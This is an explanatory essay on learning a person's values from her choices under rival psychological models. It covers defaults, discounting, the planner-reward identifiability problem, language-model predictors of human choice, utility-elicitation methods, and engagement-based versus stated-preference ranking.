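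The last row includes the most damaging cases. Suppose every route a person can take crosses a lot of lava, and she picks a longer one because it crosses slightly less. If all the other routes on the robot's list are shorter and cross less lava, the robot infers that she enjoys both lava and long walks, when she dislikes both.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should assume a long list of options rather than a short one. This makes the worst pattern less likely, but it isn't always safe, since the robot in the peanut example erred by assuming too long a list. The employee who never thought of leaving her pension plan's default is in the shopper's position, because she had only one option in mind.

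A bias can make behaviour better evidence of a person's values, provided the analyst knows about the bias. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated drivers merging into traffic. Each driver had one of four reward functions, which differed in how much they favoured speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved in much the same way whatever their preferences, so watching them supplied less than 1% of the information needed to tell the four apart. Watching drivers who planned only three steps ahead supplied half of it, because those who cared most about speed went off the road to overtake.

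But an analyst gains from this only if he assumes the right kind of bias. When Chan and colleagues used the standard Boltzmann model to interpret biased people's behaviour, the inferred values were sometimes worse than the initial guess made before seeing any behaviour. A short-sighted person who takes a small reward nearby may not have looked far enough to find the larger one, but an analyst using the Boltzmann model would infer that she doesn't think the larger one is much better.

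The exact strength of the bias mattered less. In many of the simulations, assuming the right type of bias with the wrong strength still did much better than assuming Boltzmann rationality, and so did mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another. These results don't contradict Skalse and Abate's theorem about discount rates, because the simulated people had simple reward functions, with only three adjustable numbers in the main experiment. The results suggest that a list of rival psychologies should cover many types of bias before it covers many strengths of one type.

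### Inferring the values again under rival psychologies

In an online discussion of a plan to assemble a person's preferences from her mental models, one reader objected that the plan took a single theory of the mind for granted. It assumed a conscious and an unconscious part, but someone who started from Freud's libido, ego and superego might obtain different values. The reader proposed making the psychological theory an independent input, backed by research, that could be replaced without changing the rest of the method. The plan's author agreed that the outcomes might differ, but asked whether either would be dramatically wrong. An analyst can investigate this by running the method with each theory and comparing the results.

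*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) makes a similar suggestion for the reward functions used to train language models. It proposes using cognitive models to test how robust a learned reward is to different assumptions about human thinking.

The analyst should first write down the conclusions that affect what the assistant will do, such as "A is better for this person than B". He can then list rival psychologies, concentrating on assumptions known to do damage: how patient the person is, what she believes about the world, which options she notices, and what pulls her towards an option regardless of its value. He might add one in which her behaviour is still changing as she finds out what she likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* observes that earlier work on modelling people's errors assumed a fixed policy. He doesn't need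 to list different values of $\beta$ separately.

Next he infers the values under each psychology from the same data. The table shows the results for the person with three options. In every row, the psychology and the inferred values together reproduce her choices exactly, at 67%, 24% and 9%. The last column gives the STARC distance between that row's values and those in the first row.

| Assumed psychology | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Distance |
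|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Boltzmann, β = 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Default adds a pull of 0.5 to A | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Default adds a pull of 1.5 to A | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| She notices C half the time | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.18 |
| She notices C one time in five | −0.1 | −1.1 | 0 | 0.74 |
| Pull of 1.5, and she notices C half the time | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.89 |

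The conclusion that A is best fails in three rows, while the conclusion that B is better than C fails only if she notices C one time in five. If the analyst has good evidence that she notices C at least half the time, he can report that B is better than C under every remaining psychology on the list, and that A's rank is unresolved. An assistant could then replace C with B, but would still need a rule for deciding about A.

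This is more useful than the distances alone, because a distance doesn't show which comparison has changed. Reporting where each conclusion fails is better still. If we take one rival at a time, A stays best until the pull exceeds 1.0 or she notices C on fewer than about 21% of occasions. B stays ahead of C until she notices C on fewer than about 42% of occasions. Someone who knows the person, or who has studied defaults, can judge whether such figures are plausible without understanding the rest of the calculation.

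The analyst should also combine rivals, as the last row shows. A pull of 1.5 alone leaves C at the bottom, and so does overlooking C half the time. Together they put A at the bottom and nearly reverse the original ranking, which the analyst would have missed by testing one departure at a time.

Some rival psychologies, though not most, will clearly fail to reproduce the data. For example, a psychology that rules out her choosing C fails as soon as she chooses it once. Freedman and colleagues recommend that a robot fall back on some safe behaviour if it observes a choice that its model rules out.

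Agreement across the list is evidence only about the psychologies on it. An analyst who had listed only the first three rows would have reported that A is best, with no distance above 0.1, and would have had no warning of the fourth. Adding more psychologies helps only if they differ in ways that could affect the learned values. Ten variants of noisy choice all assume that errors have no direction, so they can all be wrong for the same reason.

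He also can't make the list complete, because by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, no conclusion holds for every possible planner. He has to leave some psychologies out, and he can't learn from her choices which ones to omit.

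## Getting the psychology from evidence other than the value data

If an analyst can't rule out psychologies using a person's choices, he may be able to use other evidence about her. He could measure how strongly defaults influence her in another setting, fix the planner to match, and only then infer her values. He would then no longer have to justify the planner by whether the values it produces look sensible. But he would need reason to think that what he learned in the other setting also holds for the choices he wants to interpret.

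### Watching people pursue a known goal

Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. She may have underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Modeling her errors as purely random doesn't distinguish between these explanations. But an analyst who had watched her do timed exercises, with a prize for finishing early, would know whether she usually underestimates or overestimates how long work will take.

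The analyst first records a person's behaviour in tasks whose rewards he knows, and adjusts the planner, his model of her psychology, until it produces that behaviour from those rewards. He then keeps the planner fixed and adjusts the rewards until it reproduces the choices he wants to interpret. In simulations by Shah and colleagues, this method recovered more of the true reward on average than assuming a wrong psychology did.

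Known rewards rule out the reversed twin, but only within the known tasks. If a player earns money for points and collects a lot of them, she isn't someone who wants money and plans backwards. But a planner is a function from rewards to behavior, and each known task shows its output for only one reward function. A planner that matches hers in every game but works against its goals everywhere else still fits all the evidence. To exclude it, the analyst has to assume that she plans the same way outside the games as in them. Shah and colleagues doubt that this holds across different kinds of task, because people may use different rules of thumb for each kind and so have different biases.

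The default example shows how much can depend on whether a bias measured in one setting carries over to another. Suppose the analyst pays the person to choose between two accounts that earn the same, and she keeps the pre-selected one 82% of the time. The log-odds are 1.5, and since neither account is better, all of that must come from the default. Subtracting it from the 1.0 he observed for A and B gives −0.5, so B is better. But she may choose more carefully between A and B, which could weaken the default's effect. The conclusion holds only if more than two-thirds of the effect carries over, and he can't tell from the game whether it does. He would do better to measure the effect in several games with different stakes and see whether it shrinks as the stakes rise.

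The goal may also be less well known than it seems. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Psych-101, a large collection of psychology experiments that differ greatly in how clear the participant's goal is. Some tasks have a right answer, such as remembering whether a letter matches the one shown two steps earlier. In another, participants choose between lotteries that count towards their bonus. One lottery gives 3 points for certain, and the other gives 4 points with 80% probability, which is worth 3.2 on average. A participant who takes the 3 points has made a mistake if she wants as many points as possible, but not if she dislikes risk. In a third task, participants see three words, such as "tablet", "fox" and "vent", and pick the odd one out, and there is no goal to score their choices against.

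An analyst can safely fit a planner only to tasks of the first kind, and even then must assume that participants care more about answering correctly than about finishing early. This assumption is still normative, but it is much easier to defend than one about what someone wants from a pension, because the experimenter can raise the payment and see whether accuracy improves.

### Swapping the default

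The analyst can avoid carrying anything over from a game if he can change how the real options appear. Suppose he makes B the default and the person now picks A only 12% of the time. The log-odds of picking A fall from 1.0 to −2.0. Let $v$ be the value of A minus the value of B, and let $d$ be the pull of the default. Then

$$v+d=1.0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad v-d=-2.0$$

Adding the equations gives $v=-0.5$, and subtracting them gives $d=1.5$. B is better by 0.5, provided that the pull is a mistake.

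The calculation assumes that the default pulls equally hard towards A and B, and that its pull adds to the log-odds. The second assumption could easily be wrong. She might instead ignore the question on some occasions, take whatever is pre-selected, and choose carefully the rest of the time. The share of occasions on which she ignores it must then be the gap between 73% and 12%, which is 61%. On the other 39% she picks A about three times in ten, which puts B ahead by 0.8. Removing the default would help to separate the two accounts:

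| Default option | Chance that she picks A, if defaults pull her by 1.5 | Chance that she picks A, if she ignores the question 61% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | 73% |
| B | 12% | 12% |
| Neither | 38% | 31% |

Telling 38% from 31% takes a few hundred choices, more than most people make about any one thing. But the analyst may not need to distinguish them, because B is better under either account.

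A more serious alternative is that she likes keeping what she has. If this liking is real and worth 1.5 to her, then A is better for her by 1.0 while she has A, and B is better by 2.0 while she has B. This explanation predicts exactly the percentages in the middle column. The analyst can partly test it by requiring a click to confirm the default as well as a click to change it. If the pull of the default disappears, it probably came from the effort of switching or from inattention, since this liking shouldn't depend on the number of clicks. If the pull remains, he still can't tell whether the liking is real.

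Another useful change of presentation is to point an option out. In the discussion of the online post *how an alien theory of mind might be unlearnable*, one participant worried that alien observers would decide humans don't want to be rich, because we ignore profits that the aliens see all around us. Another replied that if you show someone such an opportunity and she takes it, she probably hadn't noticed it before. The same test works for the person with three options, who picks C 9% of the time. Pointing out C should change nothing if she had always noticed it, but she should now pick it 18% of the time if she had noticed it only half the time.

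The participant who proposed the test also saw that it is hard to establish what people notice, since someone may have seen an opportunity long ago, taken a better one, and forgotten it. Even when the test appears to succeed, the person may have taken the adviser's mention of C as a recommendation, in which case the rise to 18% shows that she trusts the adviser. Having the adviser mention A and B in the same tone on other occasions would give the analyst a rough idea of how large that effect is.

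### The diner who passed the donut shop

Experimenters have documented many biases by such methods, and an analyst can use their findings without repeating the experiments. The analyst includes a list of known biases in the model, then uses the person's choices to simultaneously estimate which biases affect her, how strongly, and what she wants.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. A hyperbolic discounter gives a reward $d$ days away a weight of

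$$\frac{1}{1+kd}$$

where a larger $k$ means less patience. With $k$ at 1, $100 today beats $110 tomorrow, which counts as only $55. Thirty days ahead, the $100 counts as $3.23 and the $110 a day later as $3.44, so she plans to wait. When the thirtieth day arrives, she changes her mind. A *naive* discounter doesn't foresee this, while a *sophisticated* one does and plans around it.

The setting is a small map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. One diner takes the shortest path towards the café but stops at the more distant donut branch on the way. If she had wanted donuts from the start, she would have gone to the nearer branch, and if she had still wanted the café, she would have kept walking. A naive discounter who prefers the café would behave this way. A second diner takes a longer route to the café to avoid the donut shop, as a sophisticated discounter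 would.

The program considers many combinations of preferences, beliefs about which places are open, type of discounting, impatience and random error. For each combination $\theta$ it calculates how likely the observed actions $a$ would be, and then applies Bayes' rule:

$$P(\theta \mid a) \propto P(a \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)$$

It concludes from the first walk that the diner is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, she must like the café more than donuts, but not by enough to resist the donuts. If the noodle shop is closed, the second walk has another explanation, which is that she may have set out for noodles without knowing the shop was closed.

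In one case, a diner goes to the donut shop twice and the café once. A program that doesn't model time inconsistency infers that she prefers donuts and treats the café visit as noise. The full program gives a 59% probability that she prefers the café, because on that visit she went out of her way to avoid temptation.

Evans and colleagues had no access to any diner's true preferences, so they compared these inferences with those of human subjects. In the first experiment, 120 people were told that the diner knew the area and had gone to the café before. They rated four explanations of one of the two walks, and gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the diner gave in to temptation or avoided it. In the second experiment, 31 people explained the first walk and 40 explained the second, in their own words and with no background information. The program and the subjects agreed on the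 three leading explanations of each walk, and both ranked false beliefs and simple preferences above temptation. In the last experiment, 50 people saw the three visits, and 54% thought the diner preferred the café.

That 54% is weaker evidence than its closeness to 59% suggests. Its margin of error is 7 points, so it is consistent with an even split. It is also a share of subjects, while the 59% is a degree of confidence, and if every subject had been 59% sure of the café, all of them would have chosen it. The result does show that people don't simply count visits, because if they did, almost everyone would have said donuts.

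The comparison shows that the program draws roughly the same inferences about people as other people do. This agreement is useful evidence for choices about lunch, which most of us judge well, but it would not expose an error that the program and its human judges share. Evans and colleagues themselves call for an alternative to human inferences as the standard.

The list of biases in their method came from psychologists, but the program estimated each bias's strength from the same walks it used to infer the preferences. The 59% therefore depends on the assumptions built into the program, and it rises if they make very erratic diners less likely. The program will also attribute the effects of any unlisted cause to a listed one. For example, if the diner stopped to buy donuts for a colleague, the program would attribute this to weakness of will. An analyst can reduce the problem by estimating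 her impatience from a separate set of choices between sums of money, but this assumes that she is as impatient about donuts as about cash.

### Why the poker player called

The evidence so far has been behaviour, but Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which the process behind an action reveals more than the action does. A poker player has three kings and two tens, counting the cards on the table. Of the 990 pairs of cards her opponent could be holding, only the other two tens would beat her, but he has been betting very confidently. Instead of folding and giving up the pot, she calls, which means they compare hands.

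She may have called because she wants to win his money and has worked out from the cards that she almost certainly will. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his manner that he holds the tens. The two goals are opposites for this decision, yet both are consistent with the call. Suppose we could read her decision procedure. If she wants to win, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. If she wants to lose, she estimates that chance from her opponent's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. We would know her goal if we could see which procedure she was using.

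Watching Alice for longer would settle in practice what she wants, as Armstrong agrees in *Figuring out what Alice wants*, but because we already assume that she is built like other people. We could see how she responds when her opponent flirts, what she tells her closest friends, and what she does if she glimpses his cards. Without that assumption, she could want love and still act in every situation like a person who wants money. She would be a very strange human being, but behaviour alone does not rule this out.

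Examining how the decision is computed can rule her out, since the theorem about planners and rewards concerns only behaviour. But this relies on the names in the decision procedures. A line in the first version computes something called a card estimate, and the conclusion about money follows only if that quantity really is an estimate based on the cards. Philosophers and computer scientists call this the symbol grounding problem. A brain comes with no such names, so an observer has to supply them.

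Armstrong separates three levels of knowledge about an agent. Black-box knowledge covers what the agent would do in every situation. White-box knowledge adds the steps by which it gets there, but without labels. *Structured white-box* knowledge adds the labels, which show which parts hold beliefs, which hold preferences, and which select the action. He thinks a preference for simple explanations works well for getting from black-box to white-box knowledge. It fails at adding the labels, because someone can swap "beliefs" and "preferences" without changing the shape of the diagram. One can also label nearly the whole machine "action selector" and leave the beliefs and preferences only to pass information along. This labelling is the indifferent pair again, and it is simpler than the sensible one because nobody has to specify where one part ends and the next begins.

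Stricter definitions of preferences would help by ruling out some absurd labellings. For example, we expect preferences to change more slowly than beliefs, and expect a sudden change in them to accompany a personal crisis. But somebody has to supply each of these conditions, and how many would be needed is an open question. One commenter was hopeful, and pointed out that hockey teams change ends after the first period. A description that separates what a team wants from how it plays then needs only one small correction, which is an ordinary scientific reason to treat preferences as a distinct part. Armstrong answered that the division that gives the shortest description may not be the one people mean by "preferences". He may be right, but the hockey example suggests that a part of the mind that can change without changing skills or beliefs is a better candidate for a preference than one that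 can't.

Armstrong proposes looking for the moments when a person imagines a situation and marks some outcomes as better than others. A critic in the same discussion replied that the problem remains, because someone still has to decide which marks reflect the person's own preferences. When she thinks about a friend's dilemma, she models the friend's likes and dislikes, and an observer who read off those marks would attribute the wrong preferences to her. The critic expected most neuroscientists to doubt that anyone could make this approach work within ten years, but was still more optimistic about it than about any other approach to learning values.

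Meanwhile, an analyst can collect cruder evidence about the process. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I* suggests looking for regret and surprise, since both indicate that the person's own model of the situation led her to expect something else. Records of how she reached a decision are even easier to get. If the person with the default never opened the page that describes B, she is more likely to have ignored the question than to have felt a pull while weighing both options. These records have a smaller version of the labeling problem, though, because a page may be open on her screen while she is on the telephone.

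### Models that predict people in general

Each of these methods covers only a few biases at a time. Binz and colleagues instead used Psych-101 to train Centaur, the general model of human choice whose shortcuts came up earlier. They started with Llama, a language model with 70 billion parameters, added 0.15% as many new parameters, and trained only the new ones on the choices of 90% of the participants. Centaur predicted the remaining participants' choices better than specialised psychological models did in all but one of the experiments compared. On a typical choice, it gave the option the participant picked a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models.

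It also predicted behaviour well in some tasks that differed from its training data. The training data included a game about spaceships, and its predictions were still good when the same game was about magic carpets. The training data had no three-way choices between slot machines. On that task its typical probability was 66%, while the specialised model's fell to 38%, barely better than guessing.

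Critics accept much of this but dispute what it means. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) consider Centaur a significant step in prediction, but not yet a reliable substitute for participants or an accurate model of cognition. Jeffery Bowers and his colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) warns that hidden regularities in the training data may explain part of its success. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) praises the pooled data but notes that this way of working spares the researcher from designing the model. For an analyst of values, that is a drawback as well as a convenience, because no one has had to say which part of Centaur represents what a person wants.

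Namazova and colleagues point out that a simulator need not explain anything to be useful. AlphaFold, an AI system, predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold. An analyst can likewise use Centaur to measure how much a simpler psychology leaves out. Binz and colleagues tried this on an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing four experts' ratings. They gave the data to another language model, which produced the hypothesis that people pick the product with more positive ratings and consult the best expert only to break ties. This rule scored 181.7 on a measure of fit where lower is better, while Centaur scored 72.5. The researchers found that in every choice Centaur predicted and the rule did not, people had followed a better expert against the majority. Replacing the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies lowered the score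 to 71.7 and produced a psychology that a person can read and criticise.

Better prediction therefore helps an analyst find influences he had overlooked, but it does not give him a planner. Centaur maps a description of a situation to a choice, so it approximates a policy. It could serve as a planner only if changing the goal in the description produced the behaviour of someone who really had that goal. Liu and Ding's experiment is discouraging on this point, because Centaur went on predicting ordinary human choices fairly well even when it was told to answer J.

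General-purpose language models are another possible source of psychology, since they were trained on a great deal of writing about people. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked several models to predict choices between gambles, using almost 10,000 problems that people had already answered. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always taking the gamble that pays more on average, while people's actual choices correlated at only 0.48. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its answers came closer to what people do.

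Liu and colleagues then tested the reverse inference, from choices to preferences. People and GPT-4o ranked 47 choices between bags of sweets by how strongly each suggested a liking for one particular sweet. Choosing that sweet over two others together, for instance, suggests a stronger liking than choosing it over one. GPT-4o's ranking correlated with people's at 0.97, but a model of nearly rational choice matched people's ranking just as closely, at 0.98. GPT-4o and the human judges may therefore agree because both assume that the chooser is rational. A language model asked to confirm an analyst's reading of someone's values is therefore likely to repeat the analyst's mistakes.

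These subjects seem much less ready to notice human weakness than those of Evans and colleagues, who readily inferred temptation when someone walked past a donut shop. The tasks probably explain the difference. No one with a sensible plan would walk past the nearer branch and into the farther one, so the walk is evidence that something went wrong. A choice between bags of sweets provides no such evidence. If so, people allow for biases that produce visible evidence and overlook the rest, and a person who keeps a default produces hardly any.

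Liu and colleagues ran their tests in 2024, on models that developers have since replaced. In a related study, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked language models economic and financial questions designed to reveal human biases. More advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, but advanced large models often gave rational answers to questions about beliefs. A developer who uses such a model in place of human subjects could therefore get people's preferences roughly right and still miss their errors of judgement, which the developer needs to know to specify a planner.

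Suppose a later model has none of these faults and perfectly predicts the choices of the person with the default, whichever option is pre-selected. The analyst would not need to run the experiment, and the model might also describe how the default's pull varies with her mood or the time of day. But she would make the same choices whether she is attached to what she has or misled by the default, so an assistant that finds her with A would still not know whether to switch her to B.

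## Comparing values measured by methods with different biases

If a person would make the same choices whether she likes a default or is misled by it, an analyst can try measuring what she wants with a second method that is likely to err differently. An error that affects only one method should then make the two results disagree. Decision researchers have made such comparisons for decades, mostly by asking people about gambles.

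### Two ways to ask about twelve years of life

Suppose a health economist wants to know how much a patient values 12 more years of life compared with 40. Decision researchers call the value of an outcome its utility. The economist sets the utility of immediate death at 0 and of 40 more years at 1. According to expected utility theory, the value of a gamble is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the patient follows this theory, the economist can find the utility of 12 years by asking either of two questions.

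- A *certainty-equivalent* question describes an operation with an even chance of 40 years or immediate death, and asks how many years for certain would be just as good. If she says 12, then 12 years must have a utility of 0.5.
- A *probability-equivalent* question offers 12 years for certain, and asks what chance of 40 years would make the operation just as good. Her answer is the utility of 12 years.

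A patient who answered 12 to the first question should therefore answer 50% to the second. Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, asked the same people linked pairs of such questions, in both orders. Probability-equivalent questions gave systematically higher utilities.

Prospect theory, the leading account of how people actually choose between gambles, suggests that this gap arises because the patient's reference point changes between the questions. Her reference point is the outcome from which she counts gains and losses. When the 12 years are fixed, she treats them as already hers, so she sees the operation as risking a loss. When the operation is fixed and the years vary, people seem to start from death and count everything else as a gain. Losses weigh more heavily than gains of the same size, so she demands better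 odds in the first case. Misjudging probabilities can't explain the gap by itself, because if she treats a 50% chance as though it were 42%, she will do so in both questions and her answers will still match.

### Correcting the answers

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, used this account to correct the answers. Let $w^+(p)$ be the weight a person gives to a gain with probability $p$, $w^-(p)$ the weight she gives to a loss, and $\lambda$ the extra force of losses. Let $u$ be the utility of 12 years. In the certainty-equivalent question, all the outcomes are gains from death, so $u=w^+(p)$. In the probability-equivalent question, she could gain $1-u$ or lose $u$, and she is indifferent when

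$$w^+(p)\,(1-u)=\lambda\,w^-(1-p)\,u \qquad\text{so}\qquad u=\frac{w^+(p)}{w^+(p)+\lambda\,w^-(1-p)}$$

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had already estimated these quantities. By their typical figures, people give a 50% chance of a gain a weight of 0.42 and count losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains. If the patient answers 12 years to the first question and 70% to the second, the uncorrected utility of 12 years is 0.50 by the first method and 0.70 by the second. The corrected figure for the first is 0.42. For the second, the 70% chance of gain gets a weight of 0.53, and the 30% chance of loss gets 0.33, which becomes 0.74 when multiplied by 2.25 for loss aversion. Dividing 0.53 by the sum of 0.53 and 0.74 also gives 0.42.

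The experiment had usable answers from 48 people. Each answered five certainty-equivalent questions, with chances from 10% to 90%, and five probability-equivalent questions. The correction removed the discrepancy between the methods. It used figures that Tversky and Kahneman had obtained from other people, so Bleichrodt and colleagues couldn't have produced the agreement by adjusting the correction until the answers matched. The agreement is therefore good evidence that the correction captured what differed between the two types of question.

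In a later, harder test, *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005) measured how 65 economics students valued life in two states of ill health. They used five methods, in sessions at least a week apart. Three methods compared a guaranteed outcome with a gamble, and two compared one gamble with another. Under expected utility theory, the median answers for 24 years with moderate pain, some anxiety and some trouble walking imply utilities of 0.79, 0.68, 0.60, 0.49 and 0.46, on a scale where full health is 1. The two methods that compared gambles gave the two lowest values.

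Five methods make ten pairs, and the students considered two health states and three lengths of life, so there were sixty comparisons. The table shows in how many of them the two values still differed significantly under each theory.

| Theory used to interpret the answers | Differences left, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, each year worth the same | 44 |
| Expected utility, with years worth more or less as they add up | 45 |
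| Misweighted probabilities without loss aversion | 40 |
| Prospect theory, with Tversky and Kahneman's figures | 33 |
| A separate utility scale whenever one option is certain | 27 |
| Prospect theory, with figures fitted to these answers | 15 |

Tversky and Kahneman's figures had removed every discrepancy in the earlier experiment, but here they left more than half of the comparisons in disagreement. The last row shows closer agreement, but the researchers chose its figures to bring the five measurements as close together as possible. Making five numbers equal means satisfying four equations, and prospect theory had four adjustable figures, so this agreement is weak evidence. An analyst who wants to learn from convergence should settle on the correction before seeing whether the methods converge.

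### When the correction removes something she wants

Even a correction that works perfectly might remove part of a person's values. Suppose the patient can have 12 years for certain or an operation with a 60% chance of 40 years. She has said she would refuse any operation with less than a 70% chance. Using the corrected utility of 0.42, an assistant would recommend any operation with a chance above 42%, including this one. The recommendation is right if loss aversion and misweighted probabilities are mistakes. But if she values knowing that she will live to see her children grow up, the assistant has recommended a gamble she had good reason to avoid.

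Andreoni and Sprenger (2011), in *Uncertainty Equivalents*, give some support to this second reading. They found that expected utility theory describes people well when every option is uncertain, but fails near certainty for about 40% of them. Their results strongly contradicted prospect theory's account of how people weight probabilities, and the simplest explanation was a direct preference for certainty. The fifth row of the table also gives some support to this reading, because it does better than prospect theory with Tversky and Kahneman's figures, though it had two adjustable figures of its own.

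A preference for certainty might still be a mistake. The experiments are about how people choose, so the published version of the five-method study (Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues, 2007) treats consistency between methods as support for a theory that *describes* choices. To recommend an operation based on the corrected number, an analyst also has to assume that people should maximise expected utility. Decision analysts commonly assume this, but it is a normative assumption, and both methods share it. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker proposed their correction for cases where an analyst can't work through a person's inconsistencies with her.

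### The trade-off method

The correction needs an estimate of how far people distort probabilities. Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, devised questions that do without one. A patient has one of two diseases. Her doctors can't tell which, and she must choose an operation immediately:

| | Years of life if she has disease 1 | Years of life if she has disease 2 |
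|---|---|---|
| Common operation | 4 | 9 |
| New operation | 1 | ? |

The analyst asks what number in the empty cell would make the two operations equally good. Suppose she says 16. He then replaces the 9 with 16 and asks again, and she says 25. The entries for disease 1 stay at 4 and 1.

Let $s$ be the weight she gives to disease 2 and $t$ the weight she gives to disease 1. These may be accurate probabilities or wildly distorted ones. Her first answer means that

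$$s\,u(16)+t\,u(1)=s\,u(9)+t\,u(4)$$

and rearranging it, then doing the same with her second answer, gives

$$s\,[u(16)-u(9)]=t\,[u(4)-u(1)] \qquad\text{and}\qquad s\,[u(25)-u(16)]=t\,[u(4)-u(1)]$$

The right-hand sides are identical, so the left-hand sides are equal, and $s$ cancels:

$$u(16)-u(9)=u(25)-u(16)$$

The utility of 16 years is therefore halfway between the utilities of 9 and 25 years. The analyst can mark off any number of further equal steps of utility without learning $s$ or $t$.

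We can check this on people whose values we know. Suppose two patients' utility is the square root of the number of years. Having 4 years instead of 1 under disease 1 is then worth one unit of utility. The first patient gives the two diseases equal weight, so each of her answers adds one unit under disease 2, giving 9, 16, 25, 36. The second gives disease 2 twice the weight of disease 1, so each of her answers adds only half a unit, giving 9, 12.25, 16, 20.25, 25. The answers differ because the weights differ, but 16 is halfway in utility between 9 and 25 in both sequences, so the analyst draws the same utility curve for both patients.

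A certainty-equivalent question would have misled the analyst. If a patient with the same utility gives an even chance a weight of only 0.42, she will say that 6.4 years for certain is as good as an even chance of 36 years or death. If he takes the 50% at face value, he will record 6.4 years as worth half as much to her as 36, when it is worth 42% as much.

Loss aversion can also cancel out. If the patient always treats the common operation as her starting point, then in every question the new one carries the same loss if she has disease 1. Weighting that loss by 2.25 multiplies both right-hand sides by 2.25, so they remain equal.

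The same method works, within limits, for the person whose default is A. Suppose an analyst has to pay her £3 before she will give up A for B, and £8 before she will give up A for C. If her bias toward the default is equally strong both times, and each pound is worth the same to her, then B is worth £5 more to her than C, however strong the bias is. The analyst still doesn't know where A ranks relative to B and C, because the bias affects every comparison that involves A.

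### What happened when people answered

In Wakker and Deneffe's experiment on length of life, the fixed entries were 5 and 2 years, and the first question started from 6 years. Wakker and Deneffe withheld the exact probability of each disease to test the method under difficult conditions. Of 54 participants, 41 gave usable answers, which averaged 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years. The steps between these averages widen, so each extra year was worth a little less than the one before.

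The same people then answered the traditional questions about the outcomes they had just named. If expected utility theory described these people, their probability-equivalent answers for the three intermediate outcomes would have been 25%, 50% and 75%. The 20 people who answered the probability-equivalent questions gave averages of 54%, 70% and 88%. The certainty-equivalent answers were closer to what the trade-off answers implied, but still differed significantly from it.

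A second experiment concerned investments whose returns depended on an election, and 36 people gave usable answers. Here the trade-off and certainty-equivalent methods did not differ significantly. Setting the two experiments side by side shows how much the choice of method matters:

| | Years of life | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Trade-off method: how far along the range the halfway point in utility lies | 46% | 48% |
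| Probability-equivalent method: utility of that same point | 0.70 | 0.56 |

An analyst who used only probability-equivalent questions would conclude that people's values for life and for money have quite different shapes. When measured by the trade-off method, the shapes are nearly the same, and people are more cautious about life because they respond differently to the risk. The choice of method therefore determines whether the same observed caution is included in the value model or the psychological model.

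Wakker and Deneffe's interpretation is plausible, but they couldn't compare it with anyone's true utilities. The method may also introduce its own bias. Sixteen of 81 participants added the same number of years or the same sum of money each time. These answers imply that each added year or sum is worth as much as the last. The participants may have believed this, or they may only have been filling in the form the easy way.

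The method also keeps several assumptions about psychology:

- *Her weights stay the same from one question to the next.* Suppose the first patient starts giving disease 2 twice the weight of disease 1 after her first answer. She will then say 20.25 instead of 25, and the analyst will mistakenly put 16 halfway between 9 and 20.25.
- *She adds up weighted values.* Someone who looks only at the worst outcome, for example, would reject the new operation however many years it offered under disease 2.
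- *The outcomes keep their order.* Many theories allow the weight on an outcome to depend on whether it is the better or the worse one, so the years under disease 2 must always exceed those under disease 1, or always fall short of them. Gains and losses must not mix either.
- *Her answers are reasonably precise.* Each answer becomes part of the next question, so mistakes accumulate. If they are independent and of similar size, the ninth value will have about three times the error of the first.

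The analyst can test the first assumption with a second pair of fixed entries. He changes the 1 to another number and asks what should replace the 4 so that 16 years with the new operation still balances 9 with the common one. If he then repeats the next question with these entries, a person who follows expected utility theory will name 25 again. He has no comparable test for a mistake about the outcomes themselves. A patient who wrongly imagines old age as miserable will answer consistently, but every step will be wrong in the same way.

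### What people click and what they say they want

Companies that run online platforms have huge records of what people click, watch and share, and they can rank posts by how likely each is to attract such engagement. Using engagement to measure value relies on the psychological assumption that people engage more with what they want more. Asking users which posts they want to see gives a second measurement, with different weaknesses. Outrage may lead someone to click on a post and regret it a minute later, but it influences her less when she is filling in a survey. However, the survey gives her more reason to present herself as a thoughtful reader.

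Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) made this comparison on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They asked users about posts that the platform's engagement-based algorithm had selected for them and about posts from a reverse-chronological feed. The algorithm amplified angry posts that were hostile to the other political side, and users did not prefer the political posts it had selected. The researchers also found that ranking posts by users' stated preferences would reduce the amount of angry and partisan material but might reinforce echo chambers.

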